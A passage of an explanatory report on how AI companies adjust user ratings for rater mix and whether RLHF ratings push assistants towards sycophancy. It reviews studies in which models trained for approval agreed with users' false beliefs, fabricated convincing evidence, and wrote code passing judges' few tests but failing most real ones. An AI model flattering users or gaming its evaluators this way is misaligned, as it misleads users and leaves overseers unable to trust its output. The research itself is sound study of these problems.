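B leads by 8 points on the raw scores but trails by 10 when both assistants are scored for the same mix of users. This recalculation is called standardisation. The hospital formula gives the same result. Both assistants score 30 points higher with casual users than with experts, so a is −30. If the standard mix is half casual, A's score becomes 66 − 30 × (0.2 − 0.5) = 75, and B's becomes 74 − 30 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 65.

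The other parts of the hospital method also have counterparts:

| Hospital survey | AI ratings |
|---|---|
| Hospital | Assistant, or one version of it |
| Patients' age, health and language | Users' expertise and language, and the kinds of prompt they write |
| Post, phone or web survey | Thumbs, stars, side-by-side choice or annotation form |
| Lateness of reply | Whether a user rates unprompted or only after reminders |
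| Staffing, which CMS does not adjust for | Length, tone and accuracy of answers |

The adjustment needs to account for the prompts as well as the people. The same lawyer may judge an answer about a contract more harshly than a dinner recipe. At Meta, the ratio of positive to negative ratings varied with the type of use.

A company can sometimes avoid the problem by assigning users to two versions at random, as in an A/B test, so that both versions get about the same mix of people and prompts. It still needs standardisation when users choose their own assistant, when it compares this year's ratings with last year's, or when the users in a test differ from the people who will use the product.

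The rating interface needs the same care as the survey mode. If a company replaces a thumbs-up button with a five-star question on the day it launches a new model, it can't tell how much of any change in ratings came from the model. It could find out by randomly assigning users of the same model to the two interfaces. If every model in the comparison uses the same interface, no correction is necessary, just as Elliott says none is needed for surveys with a single mode.

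Comparing annotators' scores with users' scores mixes the effect of who is rating with the effect of how they rate, because annotators also fill in a different form. To separate the two effects, a company could give a random half of its annotators the same thumbs-up button that users have.

### Reweighting and its costs

A company can also weight individual ratings instead of correcting final scores, which is more useful if it wants to train on the ratings. Each rating's weight is its group's share of the target mix divided by that group's share of the pool. If the target is half casual users, each casual rating of assistant A gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5, and each expert rating gets 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625. The weighted average is again 75%.

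Large weights make the result less precise, because a few people's ratings count for a lot. The effective number of ratings is the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of their squares. With 200 casual and 800 expert ratings, this is 1,000² / 1,562.5, or 640 equally weighted ratings. If only 20 of the 1,000 came from casual users, the effective number would be about 78. Weighting can't correct for a group that is missing from the pool entirely, because it has no ratings to weight.

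Hospitals learn their patients' age, health and education from the survey itself or from their records. An AI company would usually have to guess from a user's prompts whether the user is an expert, and wrong guesses leave part of the distortion in place. Suppose the company puts one user in five in the wrong group. Many of the people it labels casual users of assistant A are then experts, and many of those it labels expert users of B are casual. After standardisation, A scores 68% and B scores 72%, so B still wins despite being the worse assistant. With one wrong label in ten, A leads by 71% to 69%, and it gets its full ten-point lead only if every label is correct.

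Asking users directly would give better labels, but the extra questions would probably put some people off rating at all. Asking only a random sample of users would put off fewer people and also show how often the guesses are wrong.

### An audit of search satisfaction

Microsoft researchers applied similar ideas to the search engine Bing. In *Auditing Search Engines for Differential Satisfaction Across Demographics*, Mehrotra, Anderson and colleagues (2017) asked whether Bing served some age groups or genders worse than others. They used two weeks of US logs from February 2016, which covered 32 million pages of results and 4 million users who had given their age and gender when they registered.

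Bing had no ratings to compare, so Mehrotra and colleagues used four signals from users' behavior. These included how often people rephrased a search, which suggests that the first results had failed, and how often they clicked on a result and stayed there for more than 30 seconds. Older users looked more satisfied on all four, while men and women looked about the same.

But older and younger users had searched for different things. About 30% of older users' searches were for a particular website, compared with 13% of younger users' searches, and these searches are easy to get right. Younger users typed rare queries more often. Mehrotra and colleagues therefore kept only cases in which people of every age group had typed the same query, seen the same first eight results and ended on the same page. Limiting the comparison in this way removed most of the age gap.

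Matching is a stricter check than the hospital formula because it compares people with nearly identical requests. However, it kept only 1.2 million of the 32 million results pages. Most of the remaining queries were popular, and search engines handle popular queries well for everybody. If Bing had served younger people badly on rare searches, the matched data might not have shown it.

A second method included all kinds of queries and used a statistical model to account for their topic and difficulty. Older users still looked slightly more satisfied, and the gap was larger for difficult queries. A third method compared pairs of people who had typed the same query, and counted only differences in behaviour so large that age-related habits alone were unlikely to explain them. It estimated the probability that a user from one age group was more satisfied than a user from another. All the estimates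 for Bing were between 0.44 and 0.56, where 0.5 means no difference.

Mehrotra and colleagues found a similar pattern at a competing search engine, so they suspected that it came from the users rather than the quality of the results. People who read slowly stay longer on a page, so a 30-second threshold may count some of them as satisfied when they are not. Adjusting for the type of query doesn't correct this, because the same time on a page means different things for different people. An AI company that treats a long conversation as a good sign has the same problem, since some people type slowly and others have to keep asking because the answers are poor.

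### Style controls on public leaderboards

Public leaderboards have adopted a correction that looks similar. Chatbot Arena is the best-known public comparison site. In *Does style matter?* (2024), LMSYS, the group behind the site, tried to explain why GPT-4o-mini, a small model, ranked so high there and why Claude ranked lower than its reputation suggested. LMSYS suspected that voters were rewarding long answers and markdown formatting, such as headings and bold text. When it controlled for both, the ranking changed.

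The control extends the Bradley–Terry formula. The score r of an answer becomes

r = s + g × x

where s is the strength of the model that wrote it, x is a feature of the answer such as its length, and g is the voters' taste for that feature. The regression estimates g from how much more often the longer answer wins than the strengths of the two models would predict. Suppose model A beats model B in 73% of votes, a lead of 1. If A's answers are 200 words longer and each extra 100 words is worth 0.3, length accounts for 0.6 of the lead. The remaining 0.4 means that A would win about 60% of votes if the answers were equally long.

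LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later added controls for the number of emojis and how positive the answer sounds. Arena, as the site is now called, warns that the analysis is observational and that a positive tone may correlate with better answers. If so, controlling for tone would remove some real quality from the score.

The hospital rules would not allow adjusting for style, because a model's developer controls how long and cheerful its answers are, just as a hospital controls how many nurses it hires. Headings may also help a reader find the right step in a long answer. A style-controlled ranking estimates how models would compare if they all wrote in the same style, which is useful for anyone who cares mainly about content. It doesn't correct for who voted or what they asked.

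Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), which describes a rival leaderboard, covers the mix of prompts and the mix of users as well as style. Publishing these mixes lets a reader judge how closely the voters resemble the people the reader has in mind.

### Modelling groups of raters

Standardisation still produces one score for each model, which can be misleading when raters have opposite tastes. Suppose half the people who ask for a letter to a landlord would choose the courteous version 88% of the time, and the other half would choose it 12% of the time. Their combined votes split evenly, so the Bradley–Terry formula gives both letters the same score, as it would if no one had a preference.

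A mixed logit model, which economists use to study how consumers choose between products, allows for differences in taste among raters. It estimates their average taste and how widely people vary around it. Caoui, of the University of Toronto, used this approach to estimate what users gain from language models. Improvements in the models' intelligence accounted for 61% of the average user's gain, and for coding the share was 71%. These figures are averages, so they do not by themselves show which users want something else.

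Like Cai and Li's filter for careless raters, this kind of model needs many votes from each person to distinguish a consistent preference from chance.

For training, a company can fit a separate reward model to each group of raters. It then has to decide how to combine them. Suppose a short answer satisfies 90% of casual users and 30% of experts, while a detailed answer satisfies 70% and 60%:

| How the company combines the groups | Short answer | Detailed answer | Choice |
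|---|---|---|---|
| By their share of current users (80% casual) | 78% | 68% | Short |
| Equally | 60% | 65% | Detailed |
| By the group it serves worst | 30% | 60% | Detailed |

A company that knows who is asking can give casual users the short answer and experts the detailed one, which would satisfy 84% of current users. Hospitals similarly adapt their care to the patient.

### Where the comparison with hospitals breaks down

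CMS calculates its corrections after the patients have gone home. The corrections make comparisons between hospitals fairer, but doctors don't use them to decide how to treat the next patient. When a company trains a model on corrected ratings, those ratings influence what the model writes, so an error in the correction affects the model's output.

The hospital formula can still help with one training problem. Suppose casual users tend to ask questions that get short answers and press thumbs-up 90% of the time, while experts get long answers and press it 60% of the time. A reward model trained on these ratings may score short answers higher because of who received them, and the assistant would then learn to give experts short answers too. Subtracting each group's average rating before training reduces this error. The adjustment matters less for preference comparisons, which already cancel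 out a rater's generosity.

But subtracting an average does not determine how much each group should count when groups want different answers. CMS has an obvious standard population, the average patient nationwide. An AI company could use its current users, the users it hopes to attract, or everyone the answers affect. Current users are convenient, but they exclude people who left because the assistant served them badly, and continuing to train for the users who remain gives those people even less reason to return.

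Some differences between groups also reflect the service itself. The National Cancer Institute's *Case-Mix Adjustment Guidance* says patients with certain traits may give lower ratings because they run into more problems with their care or because they use the rating scale differently. The HCAHPS regression can't separate these two causes. If doctors at every hospital explain things less well to sick patients, the formula attributes the low ratings to how sick patients use the scale and raises hospitals' scores to compensate.

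Race raises the same difficulty. *Case-mix Adjustment of the CAHPS Hospital Survey*, a study of 19,720 patients at 132 hospitals, found that being Black was among the most important predictors of ratings. The October 2026 adjusters do not include race. If Black patients received worse care than White patients at the same hospital, adjusting for race would hide that from anyone who saw only the adjusted scores.

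Elliott notes that hospitals with many underserved patients may score lower even after a good adjustment, and considers this a sign of real inequality rather than a failure of the method. He recommends reporting each group's scores alongside the adjusted ones. KFF Health News' *Patient Satisfaction Surveys Earn a Zero* describes a researcher's similar proposal that CMS publish scores by race, ethnicity and preferred language. For assistant A, this would mean publishing the 90% and the 60% alongside the adjusted 75%. Experts considering A need the 60%, and so does the team improving it.

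The formula also uses the same adjustments for every hospital, which works if sick patients are harder to please by about the same amount everywhere. The gap between groups of users may vary much more among AI assistants, because a developer can train one to suit a particular group. Suppose assistant C satisfies 70% of casual users and 70% of experts. Assistant A, with 90% and 60%, is better only if more than a third of users are casual. The choice of standard mix here determines which assistant scores higher, so a company that publishes only one adjusted score has made that choice for its readers.

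CMS can also use data from many hospitals to estimate the typical gap between groups, whereas a company may have only a few versions of one model. If all of those versions serve experts badly for the same reason, experts will look like harsh raters in the data. Having specialists check a sample of the answers that experts disliked would help show whether the experts are harsh or the answers are bad.

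Reweighting, like averaging, can't correct a habit that all the groups share, such as giving higher ratings to answers that agree with the rater.

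## Whether people who asked the question reward agreement

Suppose a tenant tells the assistant that the landlord has broken the law by keeping the deposit for more than a week, when the law allows a month. One answer agrees and drafts an angry letter. Another explains the rule and suggests waiting. The tenant believes the claim, but a contractor rating the same answers may not. If people favour answers that match what they already believe, the tenant's rating will push the model towards sycophancy, while the contractor's may not.

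In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) turned this worry into a conjecture about who should rate responses. The conjecture rests on a theory of how ratings that lean slightly towards agreement can produce a model that agrees far too often.

### Measuring a lean towards agreement

The theory covers prompts in which the user states or implies something false. Shapira and colleagues sort the possible answers into those that endorse the false belief and those that correct it. For any pair with one answer of each kind, let P be the probability that a rater from the pool prefers the agreeing answer. The bias statistic is the average log-odds over all such pairs:

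B = average of ln(P / (1 − P))

Answers that the model often wrote before this stage of training count for more in the average. B is positive when raters lean towards agreement, negative when they lean towards correction and zero when they lean neither way. If P is 60% for every pair, B is 0.41, and if P is 52%, B is 0.08.

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the log-odds for a single pair equal the gap between the two answers' scores. Shapira and colleagues prove that if raters' choices fit that formula and the reward model learns from unlimited comparisons, agreeing answers will outscore corrections by exactly B on average. If the choices don't fit the formula, the gap can have the opposite sign to B, but a large enough preference among raters still produces a gap in the same direction.

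B can also differ from a simple count of votes. Suppose 95% of the agreeing answers beat a correction 55% of the time, and the other 5% flatter the user so crudely that they win only 1% of the time. Raters then choose agreement in 52% of comparisons, but B is slightly negative (−0.04), because the few answers that almost always lose affect the log-odds more than the vote count. A company that only counts how often its raters choose agreement could get the sign of B wrong.

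### How optimisation multiplies the lean

In the simplest case, all agreeing answers get one score and all corrections get another. Reinforcement learning then ideally multiplies the odds of agreement, as it did for the comforting reply in the example of strained raters:

new odds of agreement = old odds × e^(β × B)

where β, the strength of optimisation, is 1 divided by λ, the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Suppose the model agrees with the false belief 30% of the time before training, which is odds of 0.43, and β is 5. These are the results for different pools of raters:

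| Raters who choose agreement | B | Odds multiplied by | Model agrees after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | −0.41 | 0.13 | 5% |
| 48% | −0.08 | 0.67 | 22% |
| 50% | 0 | 1 | 30% |
| 52% | 0.08 | 1.49 | 39% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 7.59 | 76% |

These invented numbers illustrate how a small difference between two groups of raters could have a large effect. The groups differ by only eight points, 52% versus 60%, but the second group's model agrees with the false belief almost twice as often.

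The effect also depends on how often the model agreed before training, and it is strongest when the model sometimes agreed and sometimes didn't. If the model agreed only 1% of the time, raters who favored agreement 60% of the time would push that to about 7%. A model that already gives the correct rule on deposits whatever the tenant says has few agreeing answers for training to reinforce.

In practice, answers of the same kind get different scores, which makes the effect of strong optimisation harder to predict. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while corrections score 0 except for one in 20 that is exceptionally well written and scores 3. Agreeing answers have the higher average, and with β at 1 training raises agreement from 30% to 37%. With β at 5, nearly all answers are the high-scoring corrections, and agreement almost disappears. The reverse can happen if a few agreeing answers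 have very high scores.

Shapira and colleagues checked part of the theory with three public reward models that other teams had trained on human comparisons. They took factual questions with an added mistaken guess or a challenge such as "Are you sure?" and had a language model write 64 agreeing answers and 64 corrections for each. On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. They then had another model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one that the reward model scored highest. As the theory predicts, increasing the number of answers raised agreement on the prompts where agreeing answers had scored higher and lowered it on the others. However, the researchers had used different instructions to produce the two kinds of answer, so the reward models may have favoured an encouraging tone rather than agreement itself.

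Earlier results from a commercial assistant were more mixed. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tracked three forms of sycophancy while Anthropic trained Claude 2. During reinforcement learning, the model became more likely to repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem and to praise work that the user liked. When they instead used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers, the first behavior became less common. The model was also sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so ratings used at that stage cannot be the only cause.

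One remedy is to correct the scores instead of the raters. Shapira and colleagues prove that the smallest change that stops training from increasing agreement is to subtract a fixed amount from the score of every answer that endorses a false belief. In the example with raters at 60%, the amount is 0.41, which returns the model to 30%. But the company needs a reliable way to detect when an answer agrees with a user who is wrong. A tenant who believes the claim about deposits cannot provide that information by rating the answer.

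### Why the author of a prompt might lean further

Shapira and colleagues give two reasons why raters might favour agreement. An answer that supports the user and helps them save face can seem kinder, even to a rater who doesn't share the user's belief. Raters may also favour answers that match their own beliefs, which Shapira and colleagues call self-agreement.

Raters' preference for answers that match their own beliefs should be strongest when they also wrote the prompt, because they are likely to hold the belief it expresses. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that reward models and assistants become more sycophantic when prompt writers rate the answers than when independent raters do. They did not test this, as their experiments used finished reward models and did not vary who had rated the answers.

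Suppose people who hold the false belief about deposits choose the agreeing answer 70% of the time, and people who don't hold it choose it 45% of the time. If only believers write such prompts and they rate the answers themselves, P is 70%. With the same starting point and β as before, training raises the model's agreement from 30% to 97%. If independent raters judge the answers instead and one in five of them shares the belief, P is 50% and the model's agreement stays at 30%. But if nine in ten of the independent raters share it, P is 67.5% and agreement reaches 94%. Independent labelling therefore helps most with uncommon mistakes and does little about misconceptions that most people hold, unless the raters have the time and knowledge to check.

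The conjecture also depends on prompt authors believing what they write. A crowdworker who invents a tenant with a false idea about deposits may know that the idea is false, and so have no belief of their own to defend. Their preference for responses that agree with the prompt would then be weak, even though they both wrote the prompt and labelled the responses.

People who asked the question may also reward agreement less than paid annotators do, because they have more to lose from a wrong answer. A tenant who sends an angry letter three weeks too early may sour relations with the person who holds the deposit, so the tenant should want to be corrected, while a paid rater loses nothing either way. This only helps if the tenant can tell which answer is right, and the tenant usually rates the answers before finding out. There is mild support for trusting askers from search, where people who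 had typed a query were slightly better than strangers at picking the better list of results. But they were judging which results fit what they had meant, which they know best, rather than whether they were right.

### Three sets of preference data

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, looked for a bias towards agreement in three existing datasets. HH-RLHF comes from crowdworkers who helped train Anthropic's early assistant. Chatbot Arena's comparisons come from visitors to the public site. In Community Alignment, annotators in five countries each chose the best of four answers. The researchers work at Meta, and some also helped create Community Alignment.

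They sampled up to 50,000 examples from each dataset and kept those in which the user made a claim, which left 41,783. A language model judged whether each claim was, for example, valid, invalid or contested. It also rated how agreeable each answer was on a seven-step scale, from strongly challenging the user to explicitly endorsing what they said. The main measure, a margin, is the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer was more agreeable minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

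| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Raters in all three datasets leaned slightly towards agreeable answers. The margins also depend on how often the two answers differed in agreeableness. When they did differ, raters chose the more agreeable answer 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% of the time in Community Alignment. The similar figures in the worked example, 60% and 52%, measure something different, because B covers only users who are wrong, while in many of these comparisons the user was right and agreement was the better answer.

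The grading is a weak point. When judging whether an answer agreed inappropriately, the model matched the majority of three human labellers on 92% of 299 test items. But when Bhattacharjee and colleagues had two other language models grade the HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena answers, the three graders often disagreed about which of two answers was more agreeable (kappa between 0.29 and 0.41). With all three graders, the margin was positive in every dataset and smallest in Community Alignment, so the direction of the result is more trustworthy than its exact size. Random grading errors would also tend to shrink the margins, so the real lean could be somewhat larger.

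### When the user was wrong

For sycophancy, the comparisons that matter are those in which the user needed correcting. Here the datasets differ much more:

| Kind of claim by the user | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, about facts | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
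| Contested, about morals or other people | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, about morals or other people | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
| Contested, about the nature of AI | +11.1 | +12.1 | −3.2 |

Chatbot Arena's voters strongly favoured agreeable answers to invalid claims about morals or other people, while HH-RLHF's crowdworkers hardly favoured them and Community Alignment's annotators slightly preferred less agreeable ones. If Chatbot Arena's voters represent end users and the other two groups represent paid annotators, this seems to support the idea that users reward agreement more.

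The results by stakes, meaning the harm that could follow if the assistant agreed with a user who was wrong, seem to support the same conclusion. Between low-stakes and high-stakes claims, the margin rose from 7.8 to 16.3 in Chatbot Arena, fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF, and hardly changed in Community Alignment (1.0 to 1.8). Perhaps HH-RLHF's crowdworkers became more careful when a wrong answer could do harm, while Chatbot Arena's visitors became keener to hear that they were right. But a language model estimated the stakes from the text, and a visitor who typed a high-stakes question as a test had nothing at risk.

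Other comparisons weaken the case against users. When the claim was invalid but the user seemed open to criticism, Chatbot Arena was the only dataset in which raters favoured the less agreeable answer (−3.5, against +6.7 in HH-RLHF and +4.1 in Community Alignment). Chatbot Arena voters were more likely to reward agreement when the user was defensive or wanted validation, but on contested claims from such users, the margin for agreement was about the same as in HH-RLHF (18.8 against 19.5).

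Bhattacharjee and colleagues also counted answers that clearly failed, either by not challenging a claim that needed correcting (inappropriate agreement) or by strongly challenging a valid one (inappropriate pushback). Preferred answers agreed inappropriately more often than the alternatives, but only by 2.3 points in HH-RLHF, 2.0 in Chatbot Arena and 0.1 in Community Alignment. They pushed back inappropriately less often, by 2.5, 4.1 and 0.7 points. Part of the preference for agreeable answers is therefore a reasonable dislike of being corrected when one is right.

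Even reasonable preferences can teach a model to flatter. Suppose raters choose agreement 70% of the time when the user is right and 40% of the time when the user is wrong, and the user is right in 80% of the comparisons. A reward model that can't distinguish the two cases learns the average, 64%. With the starting point and β from the worked example, training then makes the model agree with false claims 88% of the time. If the reward model could distinguish true claims from false ones, the same raters' preferences would reduce that rate to 5%. Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn of this kind of spillover and suggest auditing and reweighting the data by type of claim before training. This is the same as reweighting for case mix, but applied to claims instead of people.

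### Why these datasets can't isolate authorship

Comparing Chatbot Arena with HH-RLHF would test the conjecture only if raters had written the prompts in one dataset but not the other. Visitors to Chatbot Arena vote on answers to their own prompts. According to Anthropic, HH-RLHF's crowdworkers also rated replies to messages they had written themselves, although Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe them as judging answers "as if they had written the requests", which suggests that someone else wrote them. Since raters wrote the prompts in both datasets, the 20-point gap between the two on invalid moral claims must have some other cause.

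If the crowdworkers had instead been judging strangers' requests, the evidence would still be mixed. The gap on invalid moral claims would fit the conjecture, but the higher overall margin in HH-RLHF would contradict it. Community Alignment is harder to classify because Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe where its annotators live and how they chose between answers, but not who wrote the prompts.

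What does separate the crowdworkers from the site's visitors is probably sincerity. Crowdworkers needed something to talk about in order to be paid, while many visitors brought real questions and opinions. The gap could reflect that, but the three datasets differ in other ways too:

- **Prompts.** HH-RLHF contains more valid claims, while Chatbot Arena contains more invalid ones and more users who seemed closed to criticism. In Community Alignment, 37% of examples concern how users see themselves, compared with 13% in HH-RLHF and 10% in Chatbot Arena.
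- **Answers.** The two answers in a Chatbot Arena comparison usually come from different models. If better models also happen to be more agreeable, voters who want the better answer will appear to want agreement. The method that LMSYS used to control for length could separate the two effects, with agreeableness in place of length.
- **Instructions.** Anthropic asked its crowdworkers for the more helpful answer, and Chatbot Arena lets voters use their own standards. The team behind Community Alignment wanted to record a diversity of values, which may have led annotators to think more carefully about disagreement.

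Language does not seem to explain Community Alignment's small margin. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues kept only the English examples, the margin fell to 0.7. Among American annotators, the margin varied by type of claim, from +12.1 on partly valid factual claims to −14.2 on contested claims about themselves. But each of those figures comes from fewer than 100 choices, so chance could explain much of the variation.

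Chance may also matter in the larger comparison. Bhattacharjee and colleagues include any category with more than 100 comparisons. With 100 comparisons, half of them ties, the standard error of a margin would be about 7 points, and a 20-point difference between two such margins would be only twice its standard error. The researchers also compared many categories, which makes it more likely that a few would stand out by chance.

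### Outsiders also favour agreement

Sharma and colleagues had already found that crowdworkers in the HH-RLHF data tended to prefer answers that agreed with the user. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more polite or closer to the user's views. They then used a regression to estimate how much each feature raised the chance that a crowdworker would prefer an answer. Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the strongest predictors, though no single feature changed the chance by more than about six percentage points. Crowdworkers also tended to prefer more truthful answers. The regression predicted 71% of unseen choices correctly, about as many as a large reward model trained on the same data.

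This does not show how much asking the question affected users' ratings, because the analysis had no second group of raters for comparison. It also didn't separate users who were right from users who were wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later did so in the same dataset and found that much of the preference for agreeable answers involved valid claims.

Sharma and colleagues also ran an experiment with raters who had not asked the question. They collected 266 misconceptions, such as the idea that people use only ten percent of their brains, and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. Five crowdworkers, who could not look anything up, then chose between an answer that convincingly agreed and one that corrected the user and explained why. They usually preferred the correction, but less often when the misconception was harder to recognise.

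The agreeing answers in this experiment were unusually persuasive, since each was the one a reward model scored highest out of 4,096 attempts. Today's models can write such answers in fewer attempts, so the test may be more relevant now than it was in 2023. Sharma and colleagues expected independent raters to be more reliable than the mistaken user, but they did not have people who shared the user's mistaken belief rate the same pairs. The experiment therefore shows that independent labelling doesn't remove the preference for agreement, but it doesn't measure how much such labelling reduces that preference.

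Whether a correction includes an explanation also matters. Claude 2's reward model, which Anthropic had trained partly on human comparisons, scored the agreeing answer above a correction with no explanation for 95% of the misconceptions. It usually scored the correction higher when an explanation was included, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored the agreeing answer higher 45% of the time. Some of the apparent preference for agreement may therefore be a preference for fuller answers.

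People who didn't ask the question can also fail to notice that an answer agrees with the asker, as the crowdworkers who judged replies to Reddit posts often did. A rater who misses this will judge the answer by its warmth and fluency, and answers that agree may well be warmer.

### How users respond to being corrected

Studies that ask users about their own exchanges show that users like agreement, at least when the subject is their own conduct. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), participants who received sycophantic advice about conflicts between people rated its quality 0.38 points higher on average than those who received other advice. They also trusted it more, and their willingness to use the assistant again was 0.51 points higher.

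The advice also made them more convinced that they had been in the right, by 1.08 points, and less willing to repair the relationship, by 0.53 points. A thumbs-up from these users would have rewarded the answers that made them less willing to make peace. The increase in feeling right was larger among people who already had a good opinion of AI, so such advice may sway a company's most enthusiastic users the most.

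Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, found a more limited effect. In their study, 200 Americans each discussed three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should be standard, with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One version had instructions to put accuracy before agreement, another to be mildly sycophantic, and a third to be strongly sycophantic. The fourth had no special instructions.

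In separate tests where a simulated user kept insisting on a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version finished with the right answer 82% of the time, compared with 60% for the version without instructions and 9% for the strongly sycophantic one. But participants rated the accuracy-first version lowest. On five-point scales, it scored below the version without instructions by 0.78 points for respect, 0.64 for satisfaction and 0.52 for trust.

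The sycophantic versions, however, scored no better than the version without instructions. Naveed and Fain suggest that this is because the version without instructions was already agreeable. On one set of questions about research on language, it took the user's side 72% of the time, where 50% would be neutral. Users may punish disagreement more than they reward extra flattery. If so, user ratings would make it hard to train an agreeable model to disagree, but would not necessarily make it more flattering.

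Two features of the experiment limit what it can show about sycophancy. The policy questions had no correct answers, so agreeing with a participant was not a mistake. The accuracy-first version may also have sounded colder, and Naveed and Fain could not separate the effect of its tone from the effect of its disagreement. In a second experiment, 198 people used the same four versions for feedback on emails they had written. A language model that was not told which version each person had used gave the final drafts similar grades across all four. So the ratings from the first experiment may not predict how much each version helps.

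Both teams compared kinds of answer rather than kinds of rater, so neither tested the conjecture that people who asked the question reward agreement more than outsiders do. An outsider who read the same conversations might also have preferred the agreeable assistant, as the crowdworkers in Sharma's experiment sometimes did.

### Whether the data support the conjecture

The evidence supports the view that raters often favour agreement, but it doesn't settle whether people who asked the question favour it more than other raters do. Chatbot Arena's high margin on invalid moral claims is the best evidence that they do, though that margin probably comes from comparing two datasets in which raters wrote their own prompts. The idea remains plausible because a person who holds a belief has more reason than a stranger who doesn't to prefer an answer that confirms it. The effect is likely to be largest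 for sincere users with uncommon mistaken beliefs, and small for crowdworkers who invent their prompts.

Researchers could test this directly at fairly low cost. They could collect prompts from people who sincerely hold a false belief, write one answer to each that agrees with the belief and one that corrects it, and ask both the person who wrote the prompt and a stranger to choose between them. If prompt writers chose the agreeing answer 60% of the time and strangers 52%, about 600 votes from each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

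Including strangers who share the asker's belief would show why askers and other raters differ. If people choose agreement because they prefer answers that match their own beliefs, these strangers should choose it about as often as the askers do. If they choose it less often, something about having asked the question also matters, such as the embarrassment of being corrected. A company could address that preference by picking raters who know the subject, but only raters who didn't write the prompt would avoid the embarrassment.

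## Experiments that train models on each kind of rating

Preference data alone don't show what a model learns from people's choices, so researchers train a model on approval from a known source and test it against something the raters did not supply, such as an answer key. Most of these experiments use small models from 2023 and 2024, so they are better evidence of how training on approval changes a model than of how often current assistants misbehave.

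### Judges with a time limit

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tests whether training for approval makes a model more accurate or only more convincing. It uses two tasks where correctness can be checked. In the reading task, the model gets a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) and a question with two possible answers, and must pick one and argue for it. In the programming task, it writes a Python program, which counts as correct only if it passes all of the problem's tests, 34 on average.

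Wen and colleagues then paid people to judge answers from before and after reinforcement learning. The 35 judges of the reading task, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes per answer. Each passage takes about 15 minutes to read, so they could check only parts of it. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each and could run it on their own inputs. Judges earned more for correct verdicts.

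| Task and source of the training reward | Change in approval | Judges' error rate | Wrong answers that judges accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts of untimed judges | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three settings while true accuracy barely changed. After the model was trained on the untimed judges' verdicts, the paid judges did worse than chance. They don't seem to have tried less hard, since the reading judges used their full three minutes both before and after training, and the programming judges spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

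The trained reading model fabricated more believable evidence and argued for one answer throughout, whereas the earlier version sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to follow but passed the few tests the judges wrote. One of its wrong programs passed every test the judge wrote but only 27% of the full set. The earlier model's wrong program for the same problem passed 58% of the full set but failed the judge's first test.

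The hurried judges' ratings were used only to test the finished models, not to train them. In the reading task, the reward came from people who had no time limit or from visitors to Chatbot Arena. In the programming task, a program earned its reward by passing the two easiest tests. Wen and colleagues chose that rule because judges in a pilot wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program. The rule matched the judges' verdicts almost as well as one judge matched another (a correlation of 0.59 against 0.63), so the programming result is fair, though indirect, evidence about training on hurried judgments.

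When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for matching the answer key, accuracy rose and the trained models misled judges far less often. This suggests that the choice of reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning in general.

### Rerunning the reading task

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, set out to build on this experiment and found problems in its code. The code cut each story to fewer than 500 tokens before giving it to the model. By GPT-4o's estimate, this left 86–88% of the examples without the information needed to answer the question. The reward model was given no story, so it could judge an argument only by how it sounded.

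A model in that position cannot learn to answer correctly. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, each trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The models could earn a higher reward only by arguing more persuasively.

They then fixed the setting that used Chatbot Arena votes. They gave both models the full story, switched to Llama 3.1, a newer model that can handle long texts, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% and now increased along with reward. When they kept Llama 3.1 but cut the stories short again, accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall as reward rose, so the shortened stories alone do not explain the original result.

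The rerun covered one of the three settings and did not include human judges, so it can't show how often people would accept the repaired model's remaining mistakes. The programming task had milder faults. Its code cut off about a third of the problem statements and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense style that confused the judges. Wen's team told Chandna and colleagues that it had left out the missing information on purpose, since real judges cannot check long documents either, but the original paper does not mention this.

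Together, the two studies support a narrower claim than the first study's title makes. Approval teaches a model to persuade when neither the model nor the reward model has access to the facts, but the same kind of approval can teach accuracy when both do. Answering a question about a local tenancy law that no rater looks up is closer to the first case, and summarizing a document that the rater has open is closer to the second.

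### Simulated users who rate their own conversations

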